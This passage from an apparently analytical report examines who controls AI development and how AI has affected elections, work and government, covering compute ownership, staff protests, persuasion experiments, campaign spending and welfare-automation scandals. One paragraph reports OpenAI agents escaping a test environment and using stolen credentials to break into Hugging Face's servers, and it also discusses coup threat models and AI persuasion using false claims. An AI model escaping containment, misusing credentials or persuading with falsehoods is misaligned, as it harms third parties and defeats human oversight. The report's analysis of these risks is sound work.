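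| Fear of catastrophe could justify concentrated power | Caplan | Licences and secrecy for AI could have this effect |
| Citizens cannot follow what government does | Michael, Danaher | A remedy in one institution can weaken another |
| Developers may deceive the sponsor who pays for AI | Bostrom | The sponsor may deceive everyone, with no developers left to notice |

Some of these additions are small, such as Bengio's worry about licences, which applies Caplan's point to a particular policy. The claim that remedies shift the burden from one institution to the next is more useful, because it suggests why the obvious answer to unemployment might make the political problem worse.

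The last row changes the idea of a technical elite the most. Michael imagined a separate society of computer specialists, and Sutskever and Brockman expected individuals to lose their leverage near AGI. Davidson and colleagues go further and treat engineers mainly as witnesses, whom a plotter would want to replace first. If they are right, an AI company becomes more dangerous when it stops needing its researchers. Anyone inside the company could watch for this by counting how many people would have to agree before it could train, test and release its next model.

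## Who controls AI development: engineers, executives, owners or states

The older prediction was that the people able to build AI systems would control them. It can still be tested, because in 2026 the companies building the most capable models still needed their researchers. The evidence includes who publishes research, who owns the compute, and who gets their way when staff, directors and governments disagree.

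### The compute divide

Until about 2012, an AI researcher at a modest university used much the same computers as one at Microsoft. That year a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures. It used deep learning, a form of machine learning loosely modelled on the brain, and its makers had trained it on graphics chips designed for video games. Afterwards, researchers with many such chips could try ideas that others could not.

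Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured who gained from this change. They collected 171,394 papers that appeared between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 on AI and 47 on subjects that deep learning had hardly affected. They combined the 47 other conferences into an artificial comparison that matched the AI conferences before 2012, and used it to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning. They needed this estimate because conferences were growing anyway, so simply comparing the years before and after 2012 would have been misleading. The table gives the difference between the actual and estimated numbers, with universities ranked by the QS world rankings.

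| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 6 fewer |

They found no effect when they repeated the procedure on software engineering conferences, or when they pretended that the change had come in 2009, so the method itself is unlikely to have produced the result.

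The figures are better evidence that large firms took part in AI research than that they controlled it. A paper by one author at Google and another at Stanford counts for both groups, and most of the firms' growth came from papers written jointly with universities. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the large firms' gain fell from 44 papers to 22. Deep learning made data and skilled staff more valuable at the same time as compute, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Ahmed and Wahed argued from an analysis of the papers' wording that compute was part of the cause.

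The shortage of skilled staff made some researchers rich. Ahmed and Wahed cite salaries in the millions of dollars and a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. But high pay is a poor measure of control, since a football club may pay its striker more than the manager who picks the team.

Company ties might also influence what researchers consider good work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers published at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities they praised. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its possible harms. The share of these papers with an author at a company rose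 from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define and apply these values in ways that centralise power. This conclusion depends much more on interpretation than the counts do, because a more efficient method can let a poor laboratory train a model on one machine and also let a rich company train a bigger model. Company ties can't fully explain the silence about harm, since 98 of the 100 papers did not mention it, including those by researchers without such ties.

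Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise staff protests at Google, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the decade's advances in AI came mainly from concentrated data and compute rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Universities that wanted to study modern AI therefore depended on the companies they ought to scrutinise. Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

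In a passage that the sociologist Casilli circulated on a mailing list, Whittaker also described a power that engineers do have. When a company treats discrimination as a software fault, it lets "elite engineers" decide what counts as bias, and scholars without training in computing lose their say. Boguslaw had a similar fear about system designers. The engineers' power is narrow, though, because the company still decides which faults to look for and whether to pay for fixing them.

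### Fewer papers and more models

Companies now lead much more clearly in models than in papers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, and universities made one. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together released 42. The research group Epoch AI chose the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances or many citations, so the list leaves out much ordinary university work.

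Companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of the top 100 for 2024, and universities produced 68% of all AI publications in 2024. Publication counts alone might suggest that universities were recovering relative to companies.

More likely, companies have stopped publishing what they know. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models. If so, Whittaker's concern about independent research has become more serious, because universities that depended on companies for compute could previously at least read those companies' papers.

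Evidence about where researchers work is mixed. A 2025 paper described in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. But the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the increase went to academia, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a summary of the Stanford report. These findings can both be true if companies hire the most cited researchers and universities keep most of the others.

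Skill can still make up for some missing compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its makers did this largely by choosing the training data carefully. Whittaker's claim that the advances came mainly from concentrated resources therefore looks too strong as a general rule, although these tests don't show that OLMo equals Grok 4 overall.

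### Owners of compute and the companies that rent it

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, which include the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half.

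The power of data centre owners over the AI companies that rent from them depends on whether those companies can go elsewhere. OpenAI has rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and more recently signed with Google and Amazon, so no single supplier could easily dictate its research. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI evidently valued the rent more than keeping a rival short of chips. A long chip shortage would strengthen the owners' position, and rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year.

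The AI companies that rent data centres may also come to dominate the market. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, so the money may run out first. If it does not, power would pass from the companies that own data centres to the executives of the companies that rent them.

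Control would not pass to engineers in either case. At an AI developer, somebody has to decide how much compute each project gets, and a researcher with a good idea but no compute can do little with the idea.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against concentration. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. His results appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

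Open models' lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, but it grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any figure depends on when the lag is measured and which test is used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

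Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast and cheap. Other organisations said that their rules or their image kept them from using Chinese models. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites these figures from a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, and adds that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

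Someone who has a copy of a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who download it would have to rent those chips, often from the five companies that own most of them. Still, a customer with a copy can switch to another chip provider, and no developer can withdraw the copy. That would weaken the kind of strike Carvalho imagined, in which an AI company cuts off a whole country.

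All these estimates compare publicly available models. The exclusive-access scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on what a company keeps for itself, which a three-month lag behind its public products does not limit.

### When staff and management disagree

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon was using AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

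This was a victory for staff and the clearest case of engineers changing a large company's AI policy. But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers, and Google dropped the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025.

OpenAI's staff appeared to win an even bigger victory. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, and was supposed to hold it to its Charter, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board reportedly believed he had misled its members. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

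The staff's threat to leave was convincing because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire anyone who did. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but insisting on its choice could have left the company with almost no employees. The staff were demanding their boss's return, though, so their revolt is poor evidence that employees can overrule an executive.

Transformer names four OpenAI employees who apparently did not sign the letter, and all four had left by May 2024. One was Jan Leike, a leader of the team working on how to control superhuman AI. He had also wanted the board to resign. When he left, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed another of the four, Leopold Aschenbrenner,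 and a second researcher over alleged leaks.

Another dispute followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides gave different reasons for the dismissals.

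Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said he had learned only by word of mouth that he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

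OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors.

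Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI did not publish its evidence. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But on either account, management decided to remove the three, one of whom was, by his own description, the company's main technical contact with an outside evaluator. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats engineers mainly as witnesses, a role they are less able to fill if the people they might have to accuse can remove them.

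The size of the protest doesn't explain why some of these efforts succeeded. About one in twenty Google employees signed the letter, which asked the company to end a contract that brought in very little of its income. OpenAI's staff in 2023 wanted the same thing as their chief executive and their largest investor. The three researchers had no such ally, and management considered the matter its own to decide. Reinforcement politics would predict much the same pattern, though three famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

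Engineers can also leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, started another company, Thinking Machines, and attracted two senior former colleagues. Leaving is probably the most effective power skilled people have. But those who use it successfully become executives and owners themselves. They can dismiss engineers, and they need investors and rented chips.

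### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which weakens engineers' power to influence a company by threatening to leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who do equal amounts of work, and 300 of them quit. If people do all the work, output falls by 30%. If AI does 80% of it and can carry on without the engineers who left, output falls by only 6%.

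But if an engineer has to approve every change, and approval is the slowest step, output may still fall by 30%. Engineers' leverage therefore depends less on how much code they write than on whether the company can go ahead without their agreement. Michael's distinction between operating a computer and judging its program also applies here, because judging is the work left to engineers. However, a walkout would also give management a strong reason to let AI approve its own work.

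Automation probably affects some engineers very differently from others. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup to top researchers while trying to recruit them with enormous pay offers. Moonshot AI had only about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The chip analyst Dylan Patel thought its small, extremely talented team had made up for much of its compute shortage.

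If a few people choose what to try and machines do most of the rest, each of those few becomes harder to replace. But engineers as a group become less powerful, because a company can win over twenty people with money, or watch them closely, much more easily than two thousand. Sutskever and Brockman predicted that individuals would lose their leverage. So far this looks right for most engineers and wrong for the most sought-after, who may keep their leverage only until AI can choose research directions as well as they do.

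### Governments as rivals for control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. The controls probably kept many chips out of Chinese hands, though other factors, including heavy spending by American companies, also contributed to the fall.

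The chip controls did not keep Chinese developers far behind. The Decoder reports that early assessments of Kimi K3 put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though below the best American models. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Dean Ball, a former US government adviser who now works for OpenAI, suggested that the controls may even have encouraged China's open-weight releases, since a company without enough chips to serve many customers loses less by giving its model away. He considered this a smaller factor than the Chinese government's failure to see the danger. A state can therefore strongly influence who owns chips without deciding who has capable AI.

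Governments have more control over the factories that make AI chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Anyone who could stop its shipments could slow every frontier developer at once, though doing so would be a clumsy way to influence any one of them.

Disputes over military use test the relationship between governments and AI companies more directly. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed on whether the government could enforce its measures while the litigation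 continued.

In 2018 Google's executives gave way after its engineers objected, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's executives themselves refused. The government could punish Anthropic and buy from a competitor, but it did not get the company's agreement. If only one company had made such models, the Pentagon would have had more reason to compel it to agree and fewer alternatives. Competition between developers therefore protects a government from a company's refusal, but it also makes that refusal a weaker check on the government.

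Congress could take much more control than the Pentagon did. Transformer reported that members of Congress proposed several measures in 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December. Opponents of such laws can cite the rivalry with China. NDTV reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation.

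### How strong the case for executives is

The evidence suggests that the executives of a few large companies control AI development. They decide who gets compute, what their companies publish, which outsiders may inspect their models, and on what terms they sell to armies. They were also on the winning side in most of the disputes described here.

The evidence that engineers do not control AI development is fairly strong, because different kinds of evidence agree. Skilled people earned more and moved freely between employers, but large companies kept control of compute, and staff seldom changed a decision that management cared about. The main doubt is that engineers may often stop bad ideas in internal meetings, where outsiders would not see it.

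It is harder to separate executives from owners. Zuckerberg is both at Meta. At OpenAI, the chief executive defeated the board, but with the help of the company's largest investor. There has not yet been a visible fight between a frontier developer's chief executive and its main source of compute over something both consider vital. Burnham would have recognised the managers' advantage, but he expected owners to lose power, and the five companies that own most of the compute have kept theirs.

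The comparison with states is the least certain. Governments can tax, seize or close a company but have mostly chosen not to, so their limited control in 2026 may reflect a lack of will more than a lack of power. Better evidence will come from how a frontier developer responds the first time a government forbids it to release a finished model that its executives and investors want to sell. The equivalent for engineers would be a refusal by staff that stops such a model when nobody above them wants it stopped.

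## What happened to elections, work and government

The executives who control AI development could use it to gain power over everyone else, and so could the governments that buy their products. Earlier writers had predicted that these groups would manipulate voters, automate public offices, watch their opponents and stop needing workers. By December 2026 there was evidence on all four predictions. Much of it is hard to interpret because campaign spending, corporate profits and authoritarian rule were all growing before ChatGPT appeared, so later changes may have had causes other than AI.

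### How well AI persuades in experiments

When Helbing and his co-authors warned that platforms could swing elections, they had little evidence that software could change even one vote in a hundred. Researchers have since measured larger effects among people who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) described experiments before the 2024 American election in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. About one in 25 of the Americans and one in ten of the Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote.

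In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found the models more persuasive. Campaigns also employ skilled people, so a harder test is whether AI can persuade people better than the best of them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that ran that test with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy position, chatted by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about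 eight hours of paid preparation. The table compares each group's effect with the effect of a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

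In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper, also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra willingness to donate had disappeared within about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

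Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such systems might give more power to rich campaigns, companies and states, which could afford the best ones. Even if everyone could buy them, the developers would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a large one.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

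Nearly all the participants in these experiments had accepted payment to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what Helbing and his co-authors feared. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up
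- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument about politics, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

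The result leaves open whether covert arguments are persuasive when people encounter them. The chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and most people probably ask a chatbot about dinner or a spreadsheet more often than about economic policy. A company that steered every conversation towards politics might have a larger effect, but users would notice.

Even one point could matter in a close election if a company pushed millions of users in the same direction. The chatbot in the experiment opposed whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the two sides would partly cancel out, but a company with a favourite candidate would not do that. However, people who change their answer about one economic policy may still vote the same way, and a company that tried this on a whole country would have to keep its engineers from revealing it and outside testers from noticing.

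### What AI did in real elections

To persuade someone, a campaign has to reach them with a message and get them to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers have already paid for the audience.

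Most people who get a campaign's text never start a conversation. In 2026 some American candidates used AI to text voters, and one Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that its 3 million messages had led to 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2%. If every message went to a different person, and every conversation worked as well as those in the debating experiment, the average shift among everyone who got a text would be about 0.15 points out of 100. The true figure is probably lower, because few people who answer a campaign's text will stay for 14 minutes.

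Before the 2024 elections, people had worried more about faked pictures and recordings than about conversations. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. In half of them, the makers were not trying to deceive anyone. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that a few hundred dollars would have been enough to make similar material without AI. Their study covers only what journalists noticed, so it may miss fakes in private messages, and it can't show how many votes the material changed. But it suggests that AI added little to what a determined liar could already do.

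CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-made advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026. Republicans sponsored most of them. One showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed laughing at the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both men won in a Democratic landslide. Russian and Iranian influence campaigns seemed to have little effect, and three networks of accounts linked to China attracted attention mainly from one another.

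A party can lose an election even if its advertisements work, because it might have lost by more without them. The 2026 results therefore rule out only an effect large enough to overcome the unpopularity of the party in power. CNA's experts also warned that some foreign interference may not have come to light. Still, Tadepalli (2026) reasonably argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, somebody should have found clear signs of it by now. AI persuasion probably has less effect in elections than in studies mostly because it reaches too few people. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that gaining real influence may be harder than persuading someone in a study.

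### What AI money bought

AI companies can also seek power through the older method of paying for campaigns. In 2026 two rival networks did this through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traces the donors through federal records, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals after the vote.

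| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These totals come partly from the groups themselves. Federal filings up to 20 October showed about $34 million from Leading the Future and $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards, according to a count summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that the network linked to Anthropic had received millions of dollars from donors it did not have to name.

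Leading the Future's better record means little because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The most expensive contest, a Democratic primary for Congress, is more informative. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Groups on the other side spent nearly $19 million for him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores lost by 39% to 35%, even though his side spent more than twice as much.

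Winning candidates also did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

The money may be more effective at stopping laws than at choosing lawmakers. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 of the 100 senators can block it. Senators who have seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide to avoid the subject, though nobody has measured how many have done so.

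In this contest owners and executives used their wealth against one another, and engineers made a difference only once. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but he dropped the plan amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. The employees apparently helped to restrain an executive without the support of a powerful ally, though only over the second half of a personal donation.

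The two networks together spent about a quarter as much as Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections. Musk's business interests go far beyond his AI company, xAI, so calling all of his spending AI money would be misleading. His spending shows that a very rich owner can outspend a whole industry's lobby without needing AI.

### Voters, laws and courts

AI companies have political allies but have been unable to prevent some laws they disliked, which suggests that they do not control politics. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for a ban. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law. The same month, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

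The 2026 elections did not help them much either. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had drafted two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in Congress. But they had help from Public First, so their victories are partly a success for one AI company over its rivals.

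Courts and regulators have restrained companies too. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from billions of online pictures, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, after civil liberties groups sued. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month in 2023. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. The judge later ordered Google to share some data with competitors and barred exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini chatbot, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

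The Google case counts against Manheim and Kaplan's claim that Sundar Pichai seemed to have more control over Americans' lives than their representatives did, because a company that must obey a judge about its own contracts is still subject to the state. But the case took four years to reach a verdict. All these decisions concerned how companies treated their customers, competitors and the people in their data, and none stopped a company from building a more capable model.

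### Workers' share of income

Garfinkel's theory implies that ordinary people would lose bargaining power before they lost the vote. One possible sign of this is a fall in labour's share of income, the part of economic output that workers receive as pay and benefits. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* reports that the US share fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Officials later revised the figure to 52.8%. A different measure, which divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which this measure is below half. The two measures use different totals, so the lower second figure does not show a further fall.

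Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income came before modern AI. The official series in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) was at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least two-thirds of the fall had happened by the 2010s.

Economists disagree about the rest:

- Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute blames workers' lack of leverage to raise their wages.
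- Raymond Robertson of Texas A&M University points to automation and a shift of income towards capital, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*.
- Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the surprising gains in productivity so far predate AI.
- The columnist McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, lists weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation, and expects AI to push the share down further.

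Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, combined several of these explanations in a speech at Yale University in November 2026. Barr said the share had begun to fall in 2001 and dropped especially steeply over the past year, though measurement problems accounted for some of this. He also said AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*. There were signs that AI was replacing some younger and less experienced workers.

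AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. Suppose workers earn $54 of every $100 an economy produces. If companies then make an extra $2 in profit by selling AI chips, and wages stay the same, workers get $54 out of $102, or 52.9%. Their share has fallen by about a point, though every worker has the same job and pay. In 2026 four large technology companies planned to spend around $650 billion on AI, so profits from the boom may explain part of the recent drop. Such profits would make owners richer and probably more influential, but would not mean that owners could do without workers.

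Garfinkel's mechanism requires owners to need workers less, and the figures don't distinguish that from ordinary profit. Employment would be better evidence. American employers created only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million the year before. Widespread automation could explain the slowdown, but so could tighter immigration policy, since the number of foreign-born workers fell by more than a million after January 2025. Unemployment was only 4.2% in September 2026, which is a long way from the "useless class" that Harari thought might emerge by 2050.

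### Two benefit scandals

The two best-known cases of harmful automation in government both concern welfare, and neither needed advanced AI. Australia's system, which the public called Robodebt, did not use machine learning. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the government divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

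Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The student's annual income was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system treated that A$500 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and issued a demand for repayment. The student then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

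Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for records. The automated system sent about that many notices a week. The government eventually demanded roughly A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who did not owe it. As in the imaginary housing ministry, automation removed the employees who might have noticed that a demand was wrong. Some remaining employees objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in 2017 that it was taking money from people who owed nothing, but the scheme continued.

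Ministers and senior officials controlled Robodebt and wanted to save money. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. From early 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the rulings stayed private and did not bind it in other cases. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a woman with legal aid. A royal commission later called the scheme crude and cruel, and neither fair nor legal.

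The scheme relied on division by 26, which anyone can understand, unlike the complicated algorithms that worried Danaher. Critics had publicly explained the mistake by early 2017, nearly three years before the scheme ended, but people lacked a ruling that the government had to follow in every case.

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved more AI, but the tax authority's program only chose whose claims to check. Officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to return the whole year's benefit, so a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 could owe all of it.

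The rule is the main reason families suffered so badly. Without it, the program would still have discriminated, but a family it picked would usually have owed a few hundred euros at most. The program had much to do with which families suffered. If officials hadn't used the program, they would have picked different families, and perhaps fewer foreign ones, but the rule would still have ruined some of them.

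The checks on the tax authority worked slowly. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the harsh rule until October 2019. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality. Two months after the cabinet fell, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election, and he later led another government. A court acted sooner in another Dutch case. In February 2020 judges in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system for predicting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy and outsiders could not check how it worked.

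### Surveillance and protest

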